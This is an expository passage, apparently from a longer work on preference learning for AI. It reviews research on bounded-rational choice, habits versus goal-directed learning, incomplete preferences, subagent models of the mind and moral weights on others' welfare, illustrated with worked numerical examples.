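In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) studied how much can be learned from a person's choices without knowing the procedure she used to make them. In one of their models, a person shortlists options by one criterion and then picks from the shortlist by another. In other models, she has a single ranking but doesn't notice every option. Their program finds every version of each model that fits a set of choices.

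They applied it to choices that knitters on a social network had made between pictures of garments. One ranking perfectly fitted the choices of 70% of the 277 people choosing among four dresses, and 50% of the 336 people choosing among five ponchos. Among the other 82 people in the dress experiment, shortlisting fitted only 5%, while the most flexible model of limited attention fitted 91%. But that model also fitted 37% of simulated people who chose dresses at random, and it fitted every random chooser in the poncho experiment, so its success there is not evidence that people choose that way. Assuming that a person has one ranking and makes a few mistakes usually identified a single ranking, whereas the models that fitted perfectly left many possibilities open.

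Their example of the problem has the same cycle as Ines's flats. Suppose she takes B when she sees all three flats at once. One explanation is that she extends her rule to three flats by crossing off C, because A is so much cheaper, and taking the better of the other two. Another is that she likes B best, then A, then C, but overlooks B when only B and C are on offer. A third is that she likes A best, then C, then B, but notices only B whenever A and B are both on offer. The program found 29 explanations, including these three, and B is her favourite in one and the flat she wants least in another. A later section covers a proof that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how she decides. Watching Ines choose among these flats again won't help, because she has already made every choice they allow, but asking her whether she had noticed flat A might.

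## Habits and goals: what laboratory studies say about learned value

Ines ignores most of what she could find out about flats, but she does look at price and quality. People acting out of habit can ignore results altogether. Someone who has changed jobs may drive to her old office on a Monday morning without wanting to be there. Psychologists have a test that separates actions like this from those that people choose for their results. They disagree about what a habit stores, and the answer matters for inferring what people want from what they do.

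### Spoiling the reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome devaluation test in the early 1980s. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, researchers let it eat pellets until it is full, or make it ill after it eats them. They then return it to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should now press less, and after moderate training rats do. After long training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food, and psychologists call that a habit.

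In 2005, the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained the difference between habits and goal-directed actions with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how much reward each action has tended to bring, so a wet walk to the café lowers its estimate for going there. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and uses this to calculate the action's value when needed.

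Suppose a pellet is worth 1, and a model-free rat moves its estimate of the lever's value a tenth of the way towards each reward. After 30 presses the estimate has risen from 0 to 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96. The rat then gets ill from a pellet in its home cage, so pellets are now worth −1 to it. The estimate stays at 0.96 because the rat wasn't pressing the lever when it fell ill, so the rat keeps pressing. A model-based rat combines "the lever brings a pellet" with "a pellet is worth −1" and stops.

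Planning gives the better answer here but takes more computation. The table is quick to use but needs a lot of experience before it is accurate. Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the two systems compete, with control passing from planning to the table as the table's estimates improve. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, found signs that the systems also cooperate. Their participants learned the payoffs of a first choice, then learned separately that the less rewarding option led to high rewards later. The results fit a model in which planning updates the table between choices by replaying old ones. If that is right, a habit can adjust to a change in someone's goals if she has had time to think it over.

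### Trying to give people habits

When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one study had shown that more training makes people more habitual, a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues with 31 participants. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016, without success.

In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Students with more practice were no worse at ignoring the signal for the disconnected wrist.

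Two other experiments repeated Tricomi's. In the first, 64 people pressed keys to earn corn chips and M&Ms for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. The three-day group had pressed about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900. When they went back to the keys, the three-day group made 0.40 fewer presses per second for the snack they had eaten and 0.44 more for the other, while the one-day group made 0.24 fewer and 0.42 more. So the longer training had not made people less sensitive to a change in what they wanted.

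The second replication, in Amsterdam, had the same result after more than 11,000 presses. Participants who trained for three days were more likely to report pressing without having to consciously remember to. An action can apparently feel automatic and still depend on what the person wants.

This is good evidence for the view that behaviour reveals preferences, since a learner that inferred these people's wants from their key presses would have been right. But the experiments may have made the change in value hard to miss. In both replication attempts, the researchers also reminded people each day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more snacks, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor.

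Later studies have had more success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a game on participants' own phones, and longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players, who got the most training and rewards, were more likely to keep acting on their goals. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses within about an hour, but the researchers excluded roughly half the participants in one version and 30% in another. They haven't yet tested whether people who respond this way have stronger habits in daily life.

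Laboratory tests of habit may not all measure the same thing. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) gave the same people six habit tasks, most with four or five days of training. They found no overlap between the approaches to measuring habits, and none of the measures was related to the habits people reported in everyday life.

### Habits without values

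Nebe and colleagues also point out a problem with treating habits as model-free learning. A model-free learner estimates value from past rewards, so it still responds to results. If the rat got ill every time it pressed the lever, its estimate of the lever's value would soon fall and it would stop. In the phone study, people who relied more on model-free learning were also more goal-directed, the opposite of what the standard account implies.

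Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed instead that habits store no value at all. In their model, each action in each situation has a strength H, which changes by the rule

H ← H + α(a − H)

where a is 1 for the action the person takes and 0 for the others, and α sets the speed of change. Reward doesn't appear in the rule. A separate goal-directed system picks actions for their expected results, and it makes most of the choices at first. Because it usually picks good actions, the habit system ends up repeating good actions without any record that they are good. Active inference includes a similar tendency to repeat past actions. Nebe and colleagues tested the idea with a task that offered no reward. The more often people had made a response in training, the more habitual it was afterwards.

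Each mistake should make the same mistake less likely if habits store past rewards, and more likely if they store repetitions.

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, the psychologist Anne Collins (2025) looked for this difference in seven data sets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of the data sets, participants learned which of three keys was right for each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. The feedback was always truthful. Every picture had two wrong keys, so when someone made a mistake, Collins could check whether that person had made it more or less often than the other possible mistake.

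People avoided repeating their mistakes when they had only a few pictures to learn, but not when they had six, in four of the five data sets with blocks that large. Late in learning, in two data sets, they even favoured the mistake they had made more often. A model combining working memory (the mind's small short-term store) with ordinary reward learning couldn't reproduce this. Even when the reward-learning part ignored mistakes completely, working memory still steered choices away from some of them, so something else must have been pushing people back towards their errors.

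The model that fitted best combined working memory with a process that strengthens the link between a picture and a key whenever the person presses that key in response to the picture, whether or not the answer is correct. In its simplest form, the strength W of the link is updated by the rule W ← W + α(1 − W). A reward learner uses the same rule after a correct answer, but after a mistake it uses W ← W + α(0 − W). Suppose α is 0.1, W starts at 1/3 for each of the three keys, and someone presses the same wrong key three times.

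| Process | Start | After one mistake | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Habit | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Collins's model turns these strengths into choices with a steep Boltzmann rule (β = 25). After a single mistake, a reward learner would press the same wrong key again 18% of the time, while the habit process on its own would press it 73% of the time. In the best-fitting version, a mistake may strengthen the link less than a correct answer does, but it never weakens it.

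Collins simulated a choice between two options that paid off with different probabilities, and the habit process alone did no better than chance. When a simple memory of each option's last result was given equal weight, the habit process came to favour the better option, because memory had led to that option often enough to start the habit. Its choices then looked much like those of a reward learner. Most laboratory tasks offer only two options, so there is only one wrong choice and habit is hard to tell apart from reward learning. This may be why reward learning has seemed to explain so much human behaviour.

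Collins doesn't rule out that people also learn values. A model that combined working memory, habit and reward learning could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it didn't fit better overall. In some earlier studies, people saw the pictures again much later without feedback, when working memory couldn't help, and their choices were consistent with reward learning. The habit model also fit best in the seventh data set, where feedback was sometimes misleading and tracking past rewards would have been more useful, but that set had only 34 people. In all seven data sets, people pressed keys to earn a point or see the word "correct", which doesn't test whether they learn to like a food or a friend in the same way.

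### Memory instead of averages

People who learn from reward may not keep a running average for each option. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs, from 1 to 100 points, drifted over time. The best standard model, which updates one estimate per option after each reward, predicted 60.6% of the choices of people whose data were not used to fit it, compared with 25% for guessing. Letting a neural network learn any update rule for those estimates raised this only to 60.8%. Adding a flexible memory of past rewards and actions raised it to 68.3%, as high as for a network with no constraints.

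Suppose one option paid 80 points and then 60, and another paid 40 and then 60. A running average that starts at 50 and moves halfway towards each reward ends at 62.5 for the first option and 52.5 for the second, so it gives the higher value to the option whose payoff is falling. People were more likely to stay with an option whose payoff had just risen, as if they expected it to keep rising.

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, had a language model write and refine short programs to predict the same people's choices. The programs predicted equally well when they simply replaced a chosen option's value with its latest reward and let the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. This implies, oddly, that a high reward on the last try should make people repeat a choice, but high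 rewards before that should make them switch, because those earlier rewards raised the value of the alternatives. The researchers then looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

The participants still seem to have wanted points, since they earned far more than they would have by choosing at random. But these results suggest that a preference learner is unlikely to recover from their choices a single value for each option that slowly approaches the option's true worth.

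### A signal for repetition in mice

Some dopamine-releasing brain cells signal a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a different dopamine signal in mice learning to turn left or right according to the pitch of a tone. This signal reflects the gap between the action the animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted, which is what the animal would need to learn habits of the kind Miller describes.

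The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits* reports that the signal from dopamine neurons that release dopamine in the tail of the striatum weakened as mice learned, but did not change when the researchers gave them a bigger drink of water as a reward. This insensitivity to reward size is notable because brain-imaging studies of people usually associate the striatum with value.

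The signal also seems to affect behaviour. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), mice with damage to this area learned normally until they were right 60–70% of the time, then improved more slowly than other mice. When the researchers silenced the area in mice that had mastered the task, their performance collapsed. The Centre, where the researchers work, says mice first learn by value and later rely on repetition alone.

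Daw, who wasn't involved in the study, told The Transmitter that the evidence would be stronger if the signal dipped when a mouse withheld an action it was expected to take, just as the reward signal dips when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, one of the study's leaders, replied that holding back often involves tensing muscles, which might set off the signal anyway. His team is still testing whether habits need the signal.

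### Values that depend on the alternatives

The value people learn for an option also depends on what else was on offer when they learned it. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found that people adjust values to the range of outcomes in a setting, which helps them learn but leads to irrational preferences. In a simple version of this adjustment, a person subtracts the worst outcome in the setting from each outcome, then divides by the difference between the best and the worst.

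*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* reports a clear case of irrational preferences. Seventy-five people chose between options grouped into sets. In some sets the options won a point or nothing, and in others they lost a point or nothing. Later, people chose between options from different sets. When a relatively good option from a losing set, worth −0.1 or −0.2 points on average, was paired with a relatively poor option from a winning set, worth 0.1 or 0.2, people picked the one from the winning set only 40% of the time, which is less often than if they had chosen at random.

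Range adaptation explains why. The option worth −0.1 comes from a set where outcomes run from −1 to 0, so its adjusted value is (−0.1 + 1) ÷ 1 = 0.9. The option worth 0.1 comes from a set that runs from 0 to 1, so its adjusted value is 0.1. If people adjusted completely, they would nearly always choose the losing option, so 40% suggests that they adjust only partly. Another model, in which people care about the points but also reward themselves for getting the best outcome available, explains the choices about as well.

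A learner that had only the later choices would infer that many people would rather lose points than win them, though nobody would say so if asked. These people want to win points but have misestimated the options, as with the low estimate for the café after one wet walk. A defender of a single utility function can therefore accept these results, but has to add that choices between options a person learned about in different places can be a poor guide to her utility function. For the same reason, someone might prefer the best dish at a bad canteen to the worst dish at a good restaurant, even though she may enjoy the restaurant's dish more.

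### Rewards made to order

People can also make something rewarding by adopting it as a goal. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, used a task like the one with pictures and keys, with six pictures per block. In some blocks, a correct key earned "+1". In others, it produced a meaningless abstract image. Before each picture, the screen showed two such images, one labeled "goal" and the other "nongoal". People learned the correct keys from these images too, but not as well.

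The first experiment, with 54 people, varied the number of pairs of images in a block from one to four. Even with a single pair, accuracy was somewhere between 3 and 10 percentage points lower when people learned from goal images than when they learned from points. Accuracy then fell by about 7 percentage points for each extra pair. People could pick out the goal image as reliably as they could "+1", so the difference wasn't due to trouble recognising it. Molinaro and Collins think that keeping a goal in mind uses some of the working memory that people need for learning.

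The second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of images at eight and varied how easy they were to summarise. In easy blocks one feature separated goals from the rest, such as when every filled shape was a goal. In hard blocks people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. Accuracy was 3 to 13 percentage points higher in the easy blocks, although participants weren't told to look for a rule. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a set of goals into a simple rule and store it in long-term memory, which frees working memory for the task. They leave open how the brain does this.

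A defender of stable utilities would say that these people wanted to do well in the experiment throughout, and that the images were only a means to that, as the vaccine was for Miriam. That seems right, although on another reading they acquired a new reward function within seconds of seeing instructions on a screen. If the defender is right, the stable part of a person's values is only distantly related to what she does. A learner that watched her seek out purple spirals for an hour and inferred that she liked them would be wrong once the goal changed in the next block.

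### What a habitual act says about present wants

Suppose Mara buys a doughnut at the station ten mornings in a row, and a learner is trying to infer whether doughnuts are worth one unit more to her than fruit or one unit less. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she would buy the doughnut 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. Ten doughnut purchases in a row are therefore about 22,000 times more likely in the first case than in the second.

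Now suppose she buys a doughnut out of habit on nine mornings out of ten. Overall, she then buys one 97.3% of the time if she prefers doughnuts and 92.7% of the time if she prefers fruit. Ten doughnut purchases favour a preference for doughnuts by only 1.6 to 1. A fruit purchase on the eleventh morning favours a preference for fruit by 2.7 to 1, which outweighs the other ten purchases.

The habit may still be evidence about the past, since something made her buy doughnuts often enough to form it. On the standard account, it was the reward she got from them. On Miller's account, it could have been that the fruit stall was closed for a month. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained a simulated agent to go to whichever of two places a cue named, with one named more often than the other. When they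 removed the part of the agent that handled goals, it always went to the more frequently named place. Some people with damage to the front of the brain similarly go to familiar places when asked to find somewhere else. They do better with frequent reminders of where they are going, so the familiar place is evidently not where they wanted to be.

Human observers often fail to allow for habit. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the same route home either two or eight times. When a shortcut opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips predicted that he would take it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. Real people are much less flexible, and in one study of virtual mazes, after nine repetitions most people missed half of the shortcuts that opened. When the researchers asked a new group how strong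 a habit the commuter would have formed, predictions that he would stay on the old route rose with the number of trips but levelled off at around 50%. When they didn't mention habits, the number of trips made almost no difference.

Observers did better when judging a man starting a new job, who has been warned that his office door jams if he turns the knob anticlockwise. They rated which way he would turn it, from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turn clockwise and 41 if they turn anticlockwise. In the anticlockwise case, they gave 33 when he grabbed the knob in a rush and 64 when he hesitated first. When he turned it the wrong way and trapped a colleague, they blamed him less if the mistake matched his habit at home.

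So people have a reasonable theory of habit but don't always use it, and a machine that learned to interpret behaviour from human judgements would probably fail in the same way. The doorknob study also suggests a partial remedy. Nebe and colleagues cite evidence that people can't override a habit in responses faster than about 600 milliseconds, so a learner could give more weight to choices people pause over. It could also borrow Adams and Dickinson's test by offering Mara a free doughnut on the train. If she still buys another at the station, she is probably buying out of habit, and the learner would find out more from a morning when the stall is closed than from another month of purchases.

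## Incomplete preferences and the mind as several agents

A habit can make Mara look as if she prefers doughnuts when she doesn't. She may also have no preference, because she has never worked out how much future health she would give up for pleasure now. Economists would call her preferences incomplete. This hardly matters for a snack, but people also get stuck over jobs, homes and whether to have children, and a machine that assumes a utility function will treat each of these questions as already having an answer.

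### Undecided or indifferent?

Nadia has two job offers, which she scores on what they would do for her career and for her family. Job A scores (5, 1), because the work is exciting but she would rarely be home. Job B scores (1, 5). She can't say which she prefers, but that could mean she likes them equally. To find out, we can compare B with A-minus, a slightly worse version of A that scores (4.5, 1). Nadia prefers A to A-minus, so if she liked A and B equally, she would also prefer B to A-minus. But she still can't say which of those two she prefers, so she was never indifferent between A and B. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test because it works equally well if we make one of the jobs slightly better.

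No single utility function fits her preferences. If a function gave A a higher number than B, she would prefer A, and if it gave B the higher number, she would prefer B. If it gave them the same number, A-minus would have a lower number than B, and she would prefer B to A-minus. She has none of these preferences. Two functions, one for career and one for family, do fit if she prefers one job to another exactly when it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. She then prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B, because the functions rank each of those pairs in opposite orders.

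The difference in kind between career and family doesn't by itself explain Nadia's difficulty. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that apples and oranges also differ in kind, yet someone can like three apples and four oranges exactly as much as one apple and seven oranges. Unlike Nadia, many people know how much family time they would give up for a better job.

Suppose she picks at random whenever she can't rank two jobs, and a learner that uses the Boltzmann rule sees her choose ten times from each pair. She takes A over A-minus every time and splits the other choices evenly. The utility function that fits best puts B halfway between A and A-minus. It predicts that she will take A over A-minus only 82% of the time, and A over B 68%. The learner has wrongly inferred that she prefers A to B, and has underestimated her only preference, which is for A over A-minus.

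### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that completeness might be unrealistic. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped it and kept their other conditions. He found that some utility function still agrees with every preference a person has, but also ranks pairs she leaves unranked. For Nadia, the sum of the two scores is such a function. It gives A 6, A-minus 5.5 and B 6, so it correctly ranks A above A-minus, but it also ranks B above A-minus, although she has no preference between them.

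Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoided this by using a set of functions. Write p ≿ q when a person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q. If her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≿ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U

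where p(x) is the chance that p gives to outcome x. In words, she finds p at least as good as q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility. When some functions favour p and others favour q, she has no preference and isn't indifferent either. If U has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility theory. The theorem covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones.

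The theorem also establishes how far her preferences determine the set. Two sets represent the same preferences when the same functions can be built from each by summing its members with non-negative weights, adding constants and taking limits. We could therefore add "career plus family" to Nadia's pair without changing the preferences it represents, because the sum goes up whenever one score rises and the other doesn't fall.

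Suppose a third job scores (2.9, 2.9). Nadia can't rank it against A or B, but a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 3 on both career and family. The theory therefore makes the surprising prediction that she will prefer the toss to the third job, even though she doesn't prefer either A or B to that job.

The pair of scores also makes her more indecisive than most people would be. She couldn't rank B against a job that scored (1.5, 1), though that job is much worse for her family and barely better for her career. A more realistic Nadia might think career deserves between a third and two thirds of the weight. She still couldn't rank A or A-minus against B, but she would prefer B if A's career score fell to 3. A wider range of weights would leave her unable to rank more pairs of jobs, so her preferences would be more incomplete.

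Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list vector-valued and interval-valued utilities as ways for AI systems to represent incomplete preferences. Intervals lose information that the set keeps. With Nadia's range of weights, A is worth between 2.33 and 3.67 and A-minus between 2.17 and 3.33. Because these intervals overlap, you can't tell from them that A is better on every weighting. Interval values also make it harder to compare people. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that turning such values into a complete ranking always requires a value judgement.

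The set can't represent circular preferences, however many functions it contains, so it can't describe Ines's choices among flats. Dembo and colleagues find both incompleteness and intransitivity in their data. They note that a model with both is coherent in principle, but that nobody has tested such a model or written one in the form that standard theories of risk share.

### Are some options impossible to rank?

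In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that some valuable options are incommensurable. Neither is better than the other, and a third option could be better than only one of them. Nadia's preferences have this pattern, and Raz thought that a choice between careers in law and music could too. His stronger example is that many people who would take a job that kept them away from their spouse for a month would be indignant if offered money to stay away. Raz thought that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what it takes to be a friend or a spouse. If so, a learner that kept asking a loving spouse for that price would be looking for something that doesn't exist.

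Ruth Chang agrees that sometimes neither option is better and the two aren't equally good, but she thinks we can still compare them. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is plainly more creative than a dreadful painter, and we can imagine a series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from that painter to Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny improvement could turn a painter we can compare with Mozart into one we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Because neither is more creative and they aren't equal, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. The argument resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to matter, but Chang denies that it fails for the same reason.

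One reply is that "better" is vague. The philosopher John Broome suggested that a case like Nadia's may resemble that of a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Chang answers that we lose nothing by settling a borderline case of baldness arbitrarily, whereas someone who chose a career that way would seem to have missed something. Another reply is that one job is better and Nadia doesn't know which. That is plausible for jobs she hasn't tried, but Chang gives the example of someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, prefers neither, and still prefers neither when the coffee becomes slightly more fragrant.

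These two replies have different consequences for a preference learner. If Nadia is ignorant, she may have a single utility function over the lives the jobs would lead to, and a week in each office would help her apply it. If "better" is vague, each function in U is one acceptable way of making it precise, and the theorem of Dubra and colleagues still describes her. In that case, more facts about the jobs might never produce a ranking.

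### Testing for incompleteness

Most choice experiments can't detect incomplete preferences because they make everyone choose. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan 2005) explains that anything an undecided person picks is something she could also have picked with complete preferences. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok 2006) shows that choices can sometimes reveal incompleteness, but experimenters looking for it have usually given people a way to avoid choosing.

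In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences complete?* (2006), people came to two sessions and chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit in the first session, for a small bonus, or wait until the second. An indifferent person would take the bonus, so waiting suggested indecision. By this measure, people's preferences were significantly incomplete. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the method assumes a link between being undecided and wanting to keep one's options open. Someone might have a clear preference in the first session and still wait because he thinks it could change before the second.

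Cettolin and Riedl used a coin toss instead. In 21 questions, people chose between drawing a ball from an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Drawing their chosen colour won them €15, and its share in the known urn fell from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points. In each question they could also let a coin choose the urn. Someone with a single estimate for the unknown urn should find the urns equally good at most once. Someone who thinks the share could be anywhere from 33% to 47% can't rank the urns when the known share is 35%, 40% or 45%.

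After the researchers excluded 20 people who made plainly worse choices at the extremes, 48% of the remaining 35 chose the coin at least twice. In a new group offered a sure €7.50 instead of the unknown urn, 90% chose the coin no more than once, so mistakes are unlikely to explain the first group's choices. But some people may choose the coin because they like gambling or want to hedge against unknown odds. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), still finds that about half of people behave in line with incomplete preferences.

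In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could prefer either gamble, rank them the same or say they didn't know how they ranked them. A program estimated each person's preferences from the answers, ignoring every "don't know", and used them to choose a gamble for her from a pair she had not seen. Saying "don't know" therefore protected her from a misleading estimate.

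About 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but people gave that answer in only 3% of all comparisons. They didn't seem to confuse not knowing with being indifferent. When the researchers asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People were undecided mostly about gambles that were very different, and indifferent between gambles that were more alike.

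The same people also answered every question in a version that forced them to choose. When they had stated a clear preference the first time, they picked the other gamble 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incompleteness that people don't know they have, and if we count them, 98% of people have incomplete preferences. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because someone who had complete preferences but slipped at random 14% of the time would almost certainly reverse at least one of more than 40 clear preferences. The questions with the most reversals were also the ones to which other people most often answered "don't know" (the correlations were 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment), which is better evidence. Still, this pattern could also arise if some comparisons are hard and lead to both mistakes and honest doubt.

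The two research teams disagree about what causes incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl trace it to uncertain beliefs, and it almost disappeared in their experiment when people compared a gamble with known odds to a sure payment. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute it mainly to uncertain tastes, and found that 37% of people still said "don't know" at least once when they knew the odds. Their different methods may explain the difference in results, because a person who knows that he can't rank two gambles may say so without wanting a coin to choose for him.

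Estimates from other methods vary even more. Nielsen and Rigotti describe an experiment in which about 10% of people were undecided, and another in which 87% marked at least one answer as unsure. In Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues' *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, people choosing between real goods could put off the choice at a small cost. About 35% did so, and the choices they did make were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than a utility function did.

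Indifference can also make people look more inconsistent than they are. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one pair of gift cards from each menu. A utility function fitted 72% of them reasonably well, meaning that at most 15 of each person's 50 choices had to be discarded as mistakes. Of this group, 83% were indifferent between at least two options.

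A minority of people seem to have real gaps in their preferences even about everyday goods and small gambles, but the gaps are usually few. A preference learner that assumed complete preferences would therefore do fairly well on questions like these. However, the gambles in these experiments involve only money, while the philosophers' cases involve careers and marriages. In a version of Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment that left out some payoffs and hid others in arithmetic, 76% said "don't know" at least once. Unlike Nadia, though, those people didn't know what they were choosing between.

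### One person as a committee

Each function in Nadia's set could belong to a different agent inside her. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this idea in a 2019 essay, *Why Subagents?* He noted that the usual arguments for a utility function rely on preferences being complete. Without that assumption, he argued, the same arguments lead to a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, that acts only when no member objects. He compared the committee to a market, where traders accept only deals that suit them. A market generally has no utility function of its own, because the trades it will make depend on how wealth is divided among the traders.

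In this model, what Nadia accepts depends on what she already has. If she has job A-minus, her career subagent vetoes a move to B, but neither subagent objects to a move to A. If she has job B, her family subagent vetoes a move to A. A learner that assumes a utility function would infer that A-minus is at least as good as B, that B is at least as good as A, and that A is better than A-minus. These inferences contradict each other, although she never acts against her own preferences. A later section covers whether such a committee of subagents can be exploited, or would make deals that complete its preferences.

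The model explains why people often stick with what they have, but so does the simpler idea that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. It doesn't predict which offer Nadia will take if both expire on Friday and she has no job to fall back on. The model's fit with her preferences is also weak evidence that she contains several agents, because any transitive ranking of finitely many options, however many gaps it has, is what some group of complete rankings would agree on unanimously. Her preferences don't even determine the number of agents, since adding a third who cared about career plus family would never change a decision.

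Older accounts of a divided self gave its parts more power over one another. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a far-sighted planner and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can't veto what a doer spends, but can limit it beforehand, for example by putting money into an account that is locked until Christmas. This model predicts that people will change course as new doers take over, whereas Wentworth's predicts that they will stay with what they have. Read and van Leeuwen's participants, who ordered fruit for next week and then switched to chocolate, behaved more like planners and doers. A committee also fits Mara poorly, because a fixed set of vetoes wouldn't make her choose differently when she is hungry. Her behaviour looks more like a contest in which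 hunger strengthens one side, as in the bidding between shards.

### A learner for each need

In 2023, Zack Dulberg, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested whether a contest like this could be useful, in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*. They simulated agents that had to find resources to keep several internal quantities near target levels, as an animal does with food and water. One kind of agent had a single learner trained on one combined reward. The other had a separate learner for each need, which estimated how good each move would be for that need alone, and the agent made the move with the highest total estimate. If the food learner gives "left" 8 and "right" 2, while the water learner gives them 3 and 6, the totals are 11 and 8, so the agent goes left.

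The agents with several learners adapted better than the single learner when the environment changed, and they kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew, which the single learner struggled to do. Part of the reason is that each separate learner has less to learn. With four needs at ten possible levels each, a single learner faces 10,000 combinations, while each separate learner faces only ten levels. The agents also explored without the random moves that engineers usually add, because once an agent had enough food, the water learner had more influence and drew it somewhere new.

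This answers one objection to theories of a divided mind, that natural selection should have replaced competing parts with a single efficient planner. When an animal has many needs and its world keeps changing, several learners may be the more efficient design. But the simulations don't show that human brains are built this way. The researchers gave each learner a need and a matching reward, whereas Nadia doesn't receive separate rewards for career and family. A better single learner might also have performed as well as the several learners did.

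The result isn't evidence against a utility function either. Dulberg and colleagues judged both kinds of agent by how well they met all their needs, and the agents with several learners did better. These agents don't have incomplete preferences, because adding up the learners' estimates always ranks one move against another, whereas a committee whose members can veto may leave some options unranked. A mind can therefore have several parts and still pursue one objective. To infer that objective from the agent's movements, an observer would have to know how hungry and thirsty the agent was at each step.

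## Moral rules, norms and agreement

Mara wants the last doughnut in the office kitchen but leaves it for a colleague. A utility function can describe this easily, because it can include her colleague's pleasure as well as her own. Other moral judgements are harder to describe this way. People sometimes object to an act that makes nobody worse off, or let one person break a rule but not another when the effects are the same.

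### Weights on other people's welfare

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, describe a person's moral outlook as a set of weights on other people's welfare. Her utility is

U = (1 − γ)R + γ Σ αⱼRⱼ

where R is her own welfare, Rⱼ is person j's welfare, αⱼ is the weight she gives to person j, and γ is how much she cares about others overall. She doesn't need a separate weight for everyone she meets, because each α comes from a few general principles, such as concern for family, for people who have helped her, or for everyone.

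Suppose Mara gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to friends, 0.2 to people in general and 0.1 to family, so γ is 0.6. A friend counts under both the friends principle and the people-in-general principle, so α is 0.5 for a friend and 0.2 for a stranger. If the doughnut is worth 3 to her and 5 to a friend, leaving it changes her utility by −0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.3, so she leaves it. If it is worth 5 to a stranger instead, the change is −0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 5 = −0.6, so she eats it.

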